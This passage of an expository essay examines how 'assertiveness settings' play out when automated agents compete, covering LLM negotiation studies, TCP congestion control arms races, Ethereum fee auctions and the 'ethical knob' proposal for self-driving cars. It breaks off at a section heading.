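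*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test, a competition in which people from dozens of countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. In a preliminary round, 254 agents haggled over a used table. After feedback, 197 agents entered the final round, where they negotiated a job contract, a rental contract and the price of a used chair. Every agent met every other agent, for a total of 180,098 negotiations. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI, so they differed only in their instructions.

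The researchers had a larger model, GPT-4.5, score each prompt from 0 to 100 on two scales. *Warmth* meant friendliness and empathy for the other side's needs. *Dominance* meant being assertive or forceful and advocating for one's own interests, for example by opening with an ambitious price. A prompt could score high on both. One of the researchers also rated a fifth of the prompts by hand, and these ratings agreed well with the model's.

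The table below converts the study's estimates into the effect of 50 extra points on either scale. "None" means the effect was not statistically significant.

| | Warmth, all negotiations | Warmth, completed deals only | Dominance, all negotiations | Dominance, completed deals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used table | +$6 | −$6 | None | None |
| Used chair | +$3 | None | +$3 | +$4 |
| Job contract | +112 points | −33 points | None | +28 points |
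| Rental contract | +226 points | −90 points | None | None |

For comparison, agents earned an average of about $37 in the table negotiation, $28 for the chair, 1,634 points for the job and 1,900 for the rental.

Warm agents usually got slightly worse terms when they made a deal, but they made enough extra deals to do better overall. In the chair negotiation, 68% of encounters ended in a deal. An earlier version of the analysis implies that 50 extra points of warmth would raise that to about 76%. The job and rental contracts covered several issues, so both sides could gain by giving way on whatever mattered less to them. Warm agents created more joint value in these negotiations too, but only because they reached agreement more often.

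Dominance raised the agent's own share in the chair and job deals. It also reduced the joint value of completed job and rental deals, though by less than half a percent.

*The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, an article by Walsh from MIT's business school, reports that aggressive agents were more likely to end in an impasse. The detailed results suggest that coldness accounted for most of this effect. Dominance had no significant effect on the chance of a deal in any of the main analyses, although a further check found that dominance on one side reduced deals in the negotiation over a used table. An agent can therefore be tough about the price without being cold. A single dial from gentle to aggressive would change toughness and coldness together, just as Tesla's profiles tie speed to lane changes.

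Two agents from the chair negotiation show the difference. The seller could return the chair to a shop for $40, and the buyer could get a similar one there for $120. An agent called The Art of the Deal, which scored 100 for dominance and 0 for warmth, had instructions to lie, attack and never settle. It turned down $125 and demanded $140, so the buyer went to the shop instead and the seller could only return the chair for $40. Therapist 2.0 scored 85 for dominance and 95 for warmth. It also opened high, at $150, but it praised and sympathised with the buyer throughout and sold the chair with a small cushion for $126, which was $6 more than the shop charged for a similar chair.

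These are only correlations, because people chose what to write. A thoughtful, friendly prompt may also have been better in other ways, and one entry at the bottom of both scales read "Be the worst negotiator possible". The two scores also explain only about 1% or less of the variation in what agents earned.

### When a hard bargain loses money

This example uses the shop prices above and invented success rates. Any chair price between $40 and $120 leaves both sides better off than going to the shop, so a deal is worth $80 to them together. Suppose a friendly agent closes 80% of its negotiations and gets half of the $80 from each deal, while a tough agent closes only 60% but gets $50 from each deal.

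friendly: 0.80 × $40 = $32

tough: 0.60 × $50 = $30

The tough agent gets 25% more per deal but earns less overall. It would have to close more than 64% of its negotiations to come out ahead. The other side's average drops much further, from $32 to 0.60 × $30 = $18, so most of the harm falls on the person who didn't choose the tough setting.

The calculation assumes that a failed negotiation earns nothing, as in the competition. In Project Deal, a seller whose talks broke down could still sell to another colleague. That may be one reason Anthropic found no sign that aggressive sellers sold fewer items.

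Tough agents can also do well even when their offers are often refused. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people, several language models and specially built statistical agents in the same bargaining games. The statistical agents earned the most, using aggressive proposals that the other players often rejected. A rejected offer may matter little in a game with many chances to trade.

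### What people did after seeing the results

Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that, in the chair negotiations, 50 extra points of dominance earned an agent about $3 and cost its opponent about $2.50. Each user therefore has a reason to raise the setting, but if both added 50 points, each would gain only about 50 cents. This is milder than a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would end up worse off. However, the statistical model adds the effects of the two agents' scores, so it can't show whether two very dominant agents clash more often than their separate scores would predict.

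Warmth works differently. In the chair negotiation, adding 50 points of warmth to an agent earned it about $3 more and its opponent about $4.50 more. Users who chose a warmer agent would therefore benefit both themselves and the other side.

Among the 157 participants who entered both rounds, the average agent became less warm and more dominant after participants saw how they compared with others. This was a move away from what had worked in the used-table round they had just finished, where warmth had helped and dominance had made no measurable difference. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that competitive pressure may have caused the shift. A simple possible explanation, based on Walsh's account, is that many participants assumed a ruthless agent would do best.

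This is some of the most direct evidence so far that people turn up a negotiating agent's assertiveness after competing. It covers only one revision, and the final round included new kinds of negotiation, so some people may have been adapting to those. With more rounds of feedback, they might have noticed that coldness was losing them deals. They might also have kept copying one another, as drivers did in the traffic model, where they copied bad driving that didn't benefit them.

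In *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, Vaccaro and Curhan (2026) propose testing this by assigning each agent a level of warmth and dominance and pairing every combination with every other, rather than scoring prompts that people happen to write. The paper contains no new data, but it explains why the pairings matter. Psychologists who study personal relations predict that dominance invites submission. If this holds for agents, the negotiation resembles a game of chicken. If dominance provokes dominance instead, two tough agents will often fail to reach a deal.

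The best setting may also change during a negotiation. Warmth could help most at the start, when the two sides are building trust, and dominance at the end, when they settle the price. The best setting may also depend on power. In an earlier experiment that Vaccaro and Curhan cite, anger won concessions only from people with poor alternatives. The numbers on a dial may be hard to interpret too, because a step from 60 to 70 might not change an agent's behaviour as much as a step from 70 to 80, or have the same effect in another model.

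### Patience as an assertiveness setting

Some instructions matter far more than tone. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between agents built on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity and a payment, and only the buyer knew how strong demand was. The instructions gave each agent a *discount factor*, which sets how much value a deal loses with each round of delay. At 0.9, a deal worth $100 now is worth $90 to that agent in the next round.

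Both agents knew the discount factors, which accounted for 90% of the variation the experiment could explain in how the two sides split the gains. A user can give their agent a discount factor that doesn't reflect how much delay actually hurts them, which is another way to misreport in the meta-game between users.

The standard theory of bargaining by alternating offers, which the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, shows why this could lead to escalation. If the side that makes the first offer has discount factor δ₁ and the other side has δ₂, the first side's share is

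(1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂)

When both factors are 0.9, the first side gets 0.1/0.19, or about 53%. If its owner raises its factor to 0.98, its share rises to 0.1/0.118, or about 85%. This gives the other owner a strong reason to do the same, and once both factors are 0.98, the first side's share falls to about 51%.

In Rubinstein's model this race wastes none of the possible gains, because the two sides agree at once. Liang and Xu's agents, however, took about three rounds on average, against 1.25 in the theoretical benchmark for their game, and the delay used up between 21% and 34% of the possible gains. When the researchers removed the cost of delay from the instructions, bargaining took longer. One inference from these two results is that two owners who both told their agents to be more patient than the owners really were could lose money while their agents held out for the same split as before.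 The most patient setting isn't always the best for an owner either, since the best choice varied with the model and with whether the agent was buying or selling.

These negotiations also raise a doubt about the competition's main lesson. The competition's GPT-4o-mini agents failed to reach a deal in 25% to 37% of their negotiations on average, depending on the task, and coldness hurt their results because of those failures. Liang and Xu's agents, some of them built on newer models such as GPT-5.2, failed in only 1.1%. The tasks and instructions also differed, so the models may not be the reason. But if newer agents almost always reach a deal, a user risks less by telling an agent to be tough.

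Nobody appears to have repeated the warmth and dominance analysis on a newer model. Vaccaro and Curhan write that the findings will need checking on different models. Project Deal used Claude Opus 4.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. By December 2026, much stronger models than any of these were available.

### From tone to model quality

Anthropic also tested whether a better model gets better deals. It ran four copies of the market at the same time and honoured the deals from only one. In two of the copies, each participant had an even chance of getting Opus or Haiku, with the same instructions either way. Random assignment makes this test stronger evidence than the comparison of friendly and aggressive users.

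People represented by Opus completed about two more deals each than people represented by Haiku (p = 0.001). For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. A broken folding bike sold for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku, with the same buyer and seller. Opening prices also mattered. For a lab-grown ruby, Opus opened at $60 and several interested buyers bid it up to $65, while Haiku opened at $40 and came down to $35.

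Anthropic concludes that model quality mattered much more than instructions, which is the best reading of the estimates. But the range for aggressive buyers in the first table includes a saving of $2.45, so the data don't rule out that tough instructions helped buyers as much as Opus did. Anthropic also has a financial interest in this conclusion, since it sells both models and earns more when customers choose the better one.

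If better models win better prices, users can compete by upgrading. Suppose using Opus costs $1 more per deal than using Haiku. A seller who upgrades alone gains $1.68 after paying the extra $1, and a buyer who upgrades alone gains $1.45. If both upgrade, the price rises by only 23 cents, so the seller is 77 cents worse off than when both used Haiku, and the buyer is $1.23 worse off. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which the two users together pay an extra $2 per deal to the company that supplies the models.

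The extra deals might make up for that, but only if better models create deals that wouldn't otherwise happen. Slight evidence suggests that better models take some of these deals from other users. The all-Opus market whose deals counted produced 186 deals, while the other three markets averaged about 199, even though two of them included Haiku agents. With so few markets, the difference could easily be chance.

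Other studies give better reasons to welcome an upgrade. In Liang and Xu's negotiations, the companies' best models achieved 98.9% of the possible gains before the cost of delay, compared with 91.0% for the most basic ones. The basic models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, and the best models never did. In *Choose Your Agent*, where 243 people traded chips in groups of three, access to a delegate built on Gemini 2.5 Flash raised the group's total gains. Players who weren't using the delegate gained 21.6% more, because it proposed trades that were good for both sides. Both sides could gain in these games, whereas haggling over the price of a used bike mostly decides who gets the money.

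A better model doesn't always win the larger share either. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* reports that buyers with weaker agents paid around 2% more in retail negotiations. But *LLM Rationalis?*, which compared people with four language models, found that better models were not better negotiators. Liang and Xu found that the more capable model usually did better against a weaker one from the same company, but not necessarily against a model from another company. When the best models from different companies negotiated, Alibaba's Qwen kept 27% of the gains as a seller and Google's Gemini kept 48%. Users would then be choosing a supplier by how its model bargains, which the supplier can change with an update.

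An upgrade race also requires users to notice that they are losing, and in Project Deal they mostly didn't. Participants rated the fairness of deals from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be chance. Their failure to notice would slow an upgrade race, but people with weaker agents would also pay more without knowing it.

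Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets*, treat the choice of model as a game. Two users, Alice and Bob, each pick a model to act for them, and a regulator sets the market's rules to make the result as fair or efficient as possible. The payoffs come from 80,100 recorded games between 13 models. In more than 50,000 comparisons, adding one model to the list often made one user better off and the other worse off.

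Sometimes a new model helped one user and hurt the other even though neither chose it. In one example, Alice and Bob start with payoffs of 0.49 and 0.50. A new model then becomes available. Under the existing rules, Alice would use it and the result would be less fair. The regulator changes the rules to limit the damage, and neither user adopts the model, but Alice now gets 0.52 and Bob 0.46. Up to about three in ten of the shifts that helped one user and hurt the other followed this pattern. Letting the regulator ban one model made the pattern more common, raising its rate from 25.0% to 40.6% in bargaining games where the regulator aimed for fairness. The calculations assume that the regulator always adopts the best rules for the available models, so the figures show what could happen in such a market, not how often it does.

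## Software that competes for a place in a queue

Negotiating agents are new, but software has competed for places in queues on its users' behalf for decades. Every download shares network links with other people's traffic, and the sending program controls how aggressively it sends data. On Ethereum, a shared online ledger, wallet programs bid for space in the next batch of transactions. In both systems, engineers have changed the queue's rules, after which a setting that had benefited users no longer did.

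### How a sender speeds up and backs off

Data crosses the internet in packets. When packets reach a router faster than the outgoing link can carry them, they wait in a buffer in the router's memory. Once the buffer is full, the router discards new packets. Senders usually don't know how much room there is, so their software must find out by trial.

Under TCP, the protocol that governs many of these transfers, each sender has a *window*, the number of packets it may have in transit at once. In the classic version, the window grows by one packet per round trip, the time it takes for a packet to arrive and a confirmation to come back. When a packet goes missing, the software treats this as a sign of a full buffer and halves the window, then starts growing it again.

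The growth per round trip and the size of the cut together make an assertiveness setting. A textbook chapter, *Further Dynamics of TCP*, derives what the classic values give. The window swings between N and 2N packets, so it averages 3N/2. Each swing takes N round trips and carries about 3N²/2 packets, one of which goes missing. If the network loses a share p of all packets, the average window is therefore √(1.5/p). The same steps with a growth of a packets and a cut of b give

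average window = √(a(2 − b) / (2bp))

At a given loss rate, a sender that grows its window four times as fast has twice the window, and one that cuts its window by 30% instead of half has a window 37% larger. Slower growth can offset a smaller cut. Floyd, Handley and Padhye (2000) studied senders that back off less sharply but still compete reasonably fairly with ordinary TCP. By the formula above, a sender that cuts its window by an eighth is no more aggressive than the classic sender if it grows its window by a fifth of a packet per round trip.

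Suppose Ruth and Omar share a link with room for 100 packets, and both use the classic values. Each has an average window of 50, and the network loses 0.06% of their packets. If Ruth's software starts growing its window four times as fast, her average window rises to 67 and Omar's falls to 33. If Omar copies her, both return to 50, but the network now loses 0.24% of their packets. In slides for a Purdue University networking course, Park presents the choice between backing off and escalating as a prisoner's dilemma. Two senders get 5 megabits per second (Mbps) each if both back off and 3 each if both escalate. If only one escalates, it gets 9 and the other gets 1.

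In Ruth and Omar's case, the race does almost no harm, because losing one packet in 400 hardly matters. The harm depends on how far senders would escalate if nothing limited them.

### When greed ruins the link

In *Selfish Behavior and Stability of the Internet* (2002), Akella, Seshan and colleagues let each *flow*, a single stream of packets between two computers, change its congestion control to get as much data through as possible. They then used analysis and simulation to find the Nash equilibria.

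The result depended on how senders recovered from packet loss. With the older Reno method and *drop-tail* routers, which discard packets only when the buffer is full, the equilibria were reasonably efficient. With newer methods such as SACK, they were very inefficient, both with drop-tail routers and with routers using *RED*, which discard a few random packets before the buffer fills. Akella and colleagues concluded that the internet of the past could have survived greedy users, but the internet of 2002 was vulnerable to them.

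A Reno sender that loses several packets at once often stops and waits for a timer to run out, so if it increases its sending rate too fast, it suffers much of the damage itself. SACK lets the receiver report exactly which packets arrived, so the sender can replace the missing ones and carry on. This helps each user, but it also reduces the harm to a sender that causes congestion. Automatic steering had a similar effect on drivers in the robot-car experiments, who stopped giving way once they could no longer crash.

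The outcome also depends on how the router drops packets. Chien and Sinclair found, according to Mishra, Tiu and Leong, that competition between two old versions of TCP could be efficient with drop-tail routers and inefficient with RED. A plausible reason is that RED spreads losses out, so an aggressive sender is less likely to lose many packets at once and stall.

Akella and colleagues also found a remedy that adds little work for routers, based on a scheme called CHOKe. When a packet arrives at a congested router, the router compares it with a packet picked at random from the queue. If both belong to the same flow, the router discards both. A flow that fills 60% of the queue has a 60% chance of a match each time one of its packets arrives, while a flow that fills 5% has a 5% chance. The flows that take up the most room therefore lose the most packets, even though the router keeps no record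 of what each flow has sent.

Users can also be aggressive without changing TCP, by using download managers such as FlashGet that open several connections at once. *TCP Connection Game* (Zhang, Towsley and Gong, 2005) analyses what happens when everyone can do this. If all connections have the same round-trip time, a user's share of the link is their number of connections divided by the total. With ten users and one connection each, everyone gets 10%. If one user opens five, that user gets 5/14, or 36%, and the other nine get 7% each. If all ten open five, each gets 10% again, but they lose more packets.

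An extra connection always helps the user who opens it, whatever the others do, so in the only equilibrium everyone opens as many as the software allows. This is a true arms race. The link still delivers as much data as before, so Zhang and colleagues measure the waste by how much the users have to send to keep it full. With a loss rate p, that is the link's capacity divided by 1 − p, and the price of anarchy is

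(1 − loss rate with one connection each) / (1 − loss rate at the equilibrium)

If the loss rate rises from 1% to 50%, the price of anarchy is about 2, because half of what the users send never arrives. As the permitted number of connections grows, the loss rate approaches 100% and the price of anarchy has no upper limit.

When Zhang and colleagues subtracted a penalty for sending data from each user's payoff, the race stopped early and the waste had a limit. They suggest that this may partly explain why download managers haven't brought the internet down. In the version where computers differ in power, users with more powerful ones got more data through.

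### CUBIC, BBR and a predicted mix

Website operators choose the algorithm that controls how fast their servers send pages and videos. One such algorithm, CUBIC, largely replaced an earlier standard, New Reno. CUBIC was better on fast, long-distance links, but Mishra, Tiu and Leong argue in *Are we heading towards a BBR-dominant Internet?* (2022) that it also spread because it was more aggressive and "not very friendly" to Reno. Operators who cared about speed had little choice but to switch.

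In 2016 Google introduced BBR, which could have repeated the pattern. CUBIC cuts its window by 30% whenever it loses a packet. BBR instead measures how fast its packets get through and the shortest round-trip time, and sends at the measured rate. In one round trip out of eight it sends 25% faster to look for spare capacity, and in the next it sends 25% slower to clear any queue. The first version mostly ignored lost packets, so it kept up its rate when CUBIC slowed down. Dropbox, YouTube and Spotify adopted BBR, most commonly citing better throughput (data delivered per second). By late 2019 it probably carried more than 40% of the internet's downstream traffic.

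Mishra and colleagues predict that BBR won't replace CUBIC completely, because its advantage shrinks as it spreads. BBR limits each flow to about twice the data needed to fill the path, an amount that engineers call the *bandwidth-delay product*. In the simplest case of the model, where all CUBIC flows back off together, this limit gives the BBR flows a joint share of the link that depends only on the size of the buffer. Solving the equations for a buffer of three times the bandwidth-delay product gives BBR half the link. With ten flows on a 100 Mbps link, that works out as follows:

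| Flows using BBR | Each BBR flow gets | Each CUBIC flow gets |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 Mbps | 6.3 Mbps |
| 4 | 12.5 Mbps | 8.3 Mbps |
| 5 | 10 Mbps | 10 Mbps |
| 6 | 8.3 Mbps | 12.5 Mbps |
| 8 | 6.3 Mbps | 25 Mbps |

When four flows use BBR, a CUBIC flow that switches to it goes from 8.3 to 10 Mbps. When five use it, a CUBIC flow that switched would drop from 10 to 8.3 Mbps, so no flow switches. The outcome is a stable mix, like hawks and doves in the game of chicken. Larger buffers favour CUBIC. With a buffer ten times the bandwidth-delay product, the same equations give BBR only about a third of the link, so about a third of flows would use it.

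The researchers tested the prediction with 50 real flows, running every possible split between the two algorithms ten times for two minutes each. The equilibria they found fell within the predicted range except with very large buffers. A mix also emerged in a test with 30 flows of different round-trip times, in which the flows with the shortest round trips did best with CUBIC.

An operator might also care about delay, but delay gives it little reason to switch algorithms on its own. The wait in the buffer was the same for every flow and hardly changed with the mix of algorithms, unless every flow used BBR.

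These were all long transfers. In a mailing-list discussion that Taht (2022) started, Neal Cardwell, one of BBR's designers, pointed out that the paper deals with large, steady flows, whereas web pages produce short ones. A short flow may finish before reaching the balance that the model describes.

In later experiments, *A Control-Theoretic Perspective on BBR/CUBIC Congestion-Control Competition* (Scherrer, Perrig and Schmid, 2025) found that the two algorithms' shares often swing back and forth, even in long flows. When BBR has gone ten seconds without seeing a new shortest round trip, it almost stops sending for a fifth of a second so that the buffer can empty and it can measure the round trip without a queue. CUBIC keeps sending, so the buffer may not empty, and BBR's measurement comes out too high (by about 34% in one experiment). BBR then allows itself more packets for the next ten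 seconds, which reduces CUBIC's share. By the next measurement, CUBIC has few packets in the buffer, so BBR measures correctly and takes less. Much of the unfairness therefore comes from a measurement error that no operator chose.

In their test with ten flows and a buffer of 1.5 times the bandwidth-delay product, the BBR flows consistently got more than an equal share, especially when there were few of them. Mishra and colleagues reason that if BBR gets more than an equal share in every mix, operators will keep switching to it until nobody uses CUBIC. The mix they predict may therefore not hold where buffers are small.

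Google has since made BBR gentler for everyone who uses it, much as a Tesla update changes every car in Mad Max mode. The second version reacts to lost packets, and Mishra and colleagues found more CUBIC flows at equilibrium when they tested it. Scherrer and colleagues report that versions two and three fluctuate less but still have drawbacks in fairness or responsiveness. *BBR's Sharing Behavior with CUBIC and Reno* (Sarpkaya, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) notes that it's unclear how far the older models apply to the newer versions.

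In *Unveiling TCP BBR Dominance in Starlink Internet*, De Silva, Pokhrel and Kua (2026) compared the third version of BBR with eight other algorithms on SpaceX's Starlink satellite network in six cities. They conclude that its advantage is a better balance of fairness, loss and delay, "not aggressive bandwidth capture". An algorithm can therefore win users by working better, as well as by taking capacity from others.

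### Giving each flow its own queue

All of these contests depend on packets waiting in one shared queue. In *fair queueing*, the router keeps a separate queue for each flow and serves the queues in turn, so anyone who sends too fast lengthens only their own queue.

In this example, three people share a 90 Mbps link, and each sends at a constant rate no matter how many packets they lose. The shared queue drops the same percentage of each person's packets.

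| | Amount sent | Shared queue | Fair queueing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ruth** | 20 Mbps | 6.4 Mbps | 20 Mbps |
| **Omar** | 60 Mbps | 19.3 Mbps | 35 Mbps |
| **A third user** | 200 Mbps | 64.3 Mbps | 35 Mbps |

With fair queueing, Ruth gets everything she asked for because it's less than a third of the link, and the other two split the rest. If Omar also sends 200 Mbps, his throughput with a shared queue more than doubles, to 42.9 Mbps, while Ruth's falls to 4.3 Mbps. With fair queueing, he still gets 35 Mbps and the extra dropped packets are all his, so he would do better to send at 35 Mbps.

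In *Making Greed Work in Networks*, Shenker assumes that users are independent and selfish and that the network's managers control only the switches. He then asks what managers can achieve through their choice of service rule. The outcome depends crucially on that rule, so a network doesn't have to rely on everyone installing considerate software. In *The Role of End-to-End Congestion Control in Networks with Fairness-Enforcing Routers*, McCullough, Raghavan and Snoeren say that operators increasingly deploy fair queueing and similar measures to stop greedy senders from taking more than their share.

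Users can get round fair queueing by opening more connections if the router treats each connection as a separate flow with its own queue. A user with five connections then gets five turns. In the earlier example with ten users, the one who opens five still gets 36% of the link, the same share as without fair queueing. A router can prevent this by keeping one queue per source computer instead, but then everyone who shares that computer shares one turn. Advertisers can similarly split one campaign into several to get round the rules of an auction.

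Equal turns also take no account of need. A surgeon on a video call gets the same share as somebody backing up holiday photos. If some people would lose much more than others by waiting, charging for priority may order the queue better.

### Bidding wars on Ethereum

Ethereum allocates places in its queue by price. Each transaction uses computing work, measured in units of *gas*, and its sender pays a fee per unit. The fee is usually quoted in gwei, or billionths of an ether, Ethereum's currency. Until 2022, *miners* collected waiting transactions into blocks, which have limited room, and received fees for doing so. *Validators* now do this.

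Before August 2021, Ethereum users bid for a place in a block through a first-price auction, and miners generally took the highest bids. A user who valued a transaction at 50 gwei and bid that much when 21 was enough would overpay by 29 gwei, but finding the right bid meant guessing what everyone else would bid.

Trading programs turned this auction into a bidding war. *Flash Boys 2.0* (2019) documents bots that looked for price differences between Ethereum's automated exchanges, and for other people's pending trades that they could profit from by trading first. Only the first bot to trade could take the profit. Since waiting transactions were public, bots could see one another's bids and replace their own with higher ones until a miner completed the block. These contests are called *priority gas auctions*.

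The losing bot usually had to pay as well, because its failed transaction still used some computation. Suppose the trade is worth $100, the winner pays its full bid and the loser pays a fifth of its own. One bot has bid $95 and its rival $100. If the first bot stops, it loses $19. If it raises its bid to $110 and the rival gives up, it loses only $10. The bot therefore has a reason to bid more than the trade is worth, although both bots would have been better off if neither had bid.

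The bots also harm other users, who have to outbid them for room in the block and lose space to the losing bots' failed transactions. *Flash Boys 2.0* also warns that large payments for a place in the order could make the ledger unstable. If an old block holds more profit than a miner can earn from a new one, the miner may try to rewrite the old one.

### A posted price in place of an auction

EIP-1559, a reform that Ethereum's founder Vitalik Buterin proposed, replaced most of this auction with a price that the system sets. Every transaction in a block pays the same *base fee* per unit of gas. Each block has a target size and can hold up to twice that. The base fee rises by up to 12.5% after a block that exceeds the target and falls after a block that is below it. Six full blocks in a row, which take a little over a minute, double the fee.

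A sender sets a *maximum fee* and a *priority fee*, or tip, and pays the base fee plus the tip, up to the maximum. The validator receives the tip, and the system destroys the base fee.

Buterin didn't provide a formal economic analysis, and respondents to a survey of Ethereum's community named the difficulty of analysing the proposal as one of its main risks. The computer scientist Tim Roughgarden supplied the analysis in *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design for the Ethereum Blockchain* (2020) and *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* (2021). When the block has room for everyone willing to pay the base fee, a user's best bid is to state the transaction's true value as the maximum and add a tip just large enough to make the transaction worth including.

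Suppose the base fee is 30 gwei, a tip of 1 is enough, and a transaction is worth 50 to Ruth. With a maximum of 50, she pays 31. With a maximum of 25, she misses a transaction that would have earned her 19. With a maximum of 80, she still pays 31, but if the base fee jumps to 60, she pays 61 for something worth 50. A maximum equal to what the transaction is worth to her is never worse than the alternatives, and she can choose it without guessing what anyone else will bid.

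The simple bid is no longer best when demand rises faster than the base fee. If 300 people will pay the base fee and the block has room for 200, the validator takes the 200 with the highest tips. The users are then in a first-price auction again, with tips as the bids, until the base fee rises enough to price some of them out.

Destroying the base fee keeps validators from secretly undercutting the posted price. Suppose the fee is 30 and Omar values his transaction at only 20. If validators kept the base fee, one could include Omar's transaction and secretly refund him 15. Omar would gain 5 and the validator would keep 15. Since the system destroys the 30, the validator would have to fund the refund itself.

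Roughgarden's guarantee assumes that miners think only about the current block, as *Base Fee Manipulation In Ethereum's EIP-1559 Transaction Fee Mechanism* (2023) points out. A miner who plans further ahead could leave blocks empty to push the base fee down, then collect bigger tips from users, who have more to spare when the base fee is lower. The miner loses the tips from the empty blocks, and other miners can benefit from the lower base fee too.

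Roughgarden expected the reform to make fees and waiting times steadier, but not to make transactions much cheaper, because no fee rule can create more room in a block. *Empirical Analysis of EIP-1559* (2022) broadly confirms this. It found shorter waits and smaller differences between the fees users paid in the same block, but little effect on overall fee levels.

### What the "Aggressive" button buys

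After the reform, MetaMask, a popular Ethereum wallet, replaced its low, medium and high fees, which were all close to the market price, with an assertiveness setting. The new options were Low, Market and Aggressive, marked with a turtle, a fox and a gorilla. The company describes the Aggressive fee as much higher than market prices and recommends it to anyone "expecting to participate in a gas war". MetaMask's *How to customize gas settings* lists the same three options for later versions.

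The Aggressive setting raises both the maximum fee and the tip. A higher maximum costs nothing if the base fee stays the same and keeps the transaction eligible if the base fee jumps, whereas a higher tip costs money every time. When a block has room for everyone, the tip buys at most an earlier place in the order, which is worthless to somebody who is just sending money to a friend. When the block is full, the tip can determine which transactions are included.

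Whether the setting is worth using therefore depends on when it is used. MetaMask introduced it because of "dramatic price spikes", which it blamed partly on *NFT drops*, sales in which thousands of people try to buy a limited number of digital collectibles as soon as they go on sale. Roughgarden's simple bid fails in these sudden surges. If every buyer in a drop chooses Aggressive, the same number of collectibles sell out at the same speed, but the buyers pay more to validators. An owner who leaves the wallet on Aggressive after the drop overpays.

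The reform didn't end the contest between trading bots because they compete for position in the block as well as for room in it, and a larger block doesn't help the bot that comes second. Much of this competition has moved to private channels such as Flashbots, where bots send sealed bids instead of outbidding one another in public. A losing bid normally never enters the block, so it costs the bot nothing and takes no room from other users. This removes much of the waste, but bots still have to bid most of what a trade is worth. *A Flash(bot) in the Pan* (2022) finds that large miners' earnings from such trades more than doubled under this system, while the traders' share shrank.

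### What it takes to make aggression pointless

Fair queueing and the base fee both remove the reward for aggression, but they have different weaknesses. Fair queueing gives everyone an equal turn, so users can cheat by pretending to be several people. The base fee is a posted price, so users gain nothing by splitting up their transactions, since ten small ones cost the same per unit as one large one. But it favours richer users, whose urgent transactions may be less important than those a poorer user can't afford to send.

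The two systems also waste different things. When senders send data too fast over a shared link, packets get dropped and have to be sent again. Most of the money that Ethereum users overbid goes to somebody else, so society loses less than the bidders do. The exceptions are the failed transactions in the old bidding wars, which used up block space and helped no one.

Both remedies require control of the bottleneck. A router can discard a greedy sender's packets, and Ethereum's software rejects any block whose transactions haven't paid the base fee. A motorway merge usually has no such control. Taking turns one car at a time would work like fair queueing, and a toll that rises with traffic like the base fee. But if Omar's car goes out of turn, nothing at the merge can send it to the back of the queue, so the rule has to be built into the cars or set by law.

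## Proposals on who should control the setting

If pushy cars can't be sent to the back of the queue at a merge, someone has to decide beforehand how hard cars may compete. That could be the user, the state, or the user within limits set by the state. Another option is to use pricing. Most of the published debate concerns a rarer situation, in which a self-driving car can't avoid a crash and has to choose whom to hit. Only some of the arguments in that debate apply to ordinary traffic.

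### Leaving the choice to users

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, imagine a dial with altruistic, impartial and egoistic positions. In the continuous version, the passenger's life has a weight of x and another person's life has a weight of 1 − x. When the car must either swerve and risk its passenger or go straight and risk a pedestrian, it compares two figures and picks the action with the lower one:

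swerving = x × chance that the passenger dies

going straight = (1 − x) × chance that the pedestrian dies

Suppose x is 0.6, so the passenger counts one and a half times as much as the pedestrian. If swerving has a 50% chance of killing the passenger and going straight has a 90% chance of killing the pedestrian, the weighted risks are 0.30 (0.6 × 0.5) and 0.36 (0.4 × 0.9), so the car swerves. If the pedestrian's risk is 70%, the weighted risk of going straight drops to 0.28 and the car goes straight, though an impartial car would still swerve.

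The case for the knob is partly legal. A human driver who stays on course to save their own life can often plead necessity. A programmer who makes the same decision in advance is in no danger, so the defence may not be available. Letting the passenger choose restores the defence in some cases. Contissa and colleagues also see problems with letting the state or carmakers decide. Many people might refuse to ride in a car that the state had programmed to be impartial, and would then miss out on its safety benefits. Carmakers would compete for customers by putting passengers' safety ahead of pedestrians'.

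The necessity argument doesn't apply to merging, because the defence requires a danger of serious injury and Ruth would only lose a few seconds. The arguments from autonomy and responsibility apply better, because owners differ in how much a delay matters to them, and it is fair to hold an owner who benefits from an aggressive setting responsible for it.

The knob would also have a fairly mild effect in traffic, because its scale ends at complete indifference to the other person and, unlike the social value orientation scale, has no position for spite. If two cars apply the same x to their owners' payoffs in the game of chicken, with a prize of 10 and a clash cost of 40, each presses with probability (2x − 1)/4 when x is above 0.5 and never presses when x is below 0.5. Even if every owner chose x = 1, only a quarter of cars would press, the same stable mix as before.

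The best objection to letting users control the setting is that the people put at risk have no say. Contissa and colleagues give the example of a passenger who values their own life 99 times as much as anyone else's, and whose car would therefore kill a pedestrian for certain to spare the passenger a 2% risk of death. They propose that the law limit how selfish a setting can be and that insurers charge more for selfish settings. They also argue that a manufacturer should share the liability if its car lets users choose an illegal setting.

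Higher insurance premiums for assertive settings would address only part of the harm at a merge. Insurers pay for crashes, so the premiums wouldn't reflect the few seconds each driver behind loses.

Under this proposal, courts and insurers would enforce the limits, mostly after something had gone wrong. An owner could tell the insurer that the car was set to impartial and then switch to egoistic on the road. To prevent this, the car would have to record its setting and the insurer would need access to the record.

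### One rule for every car

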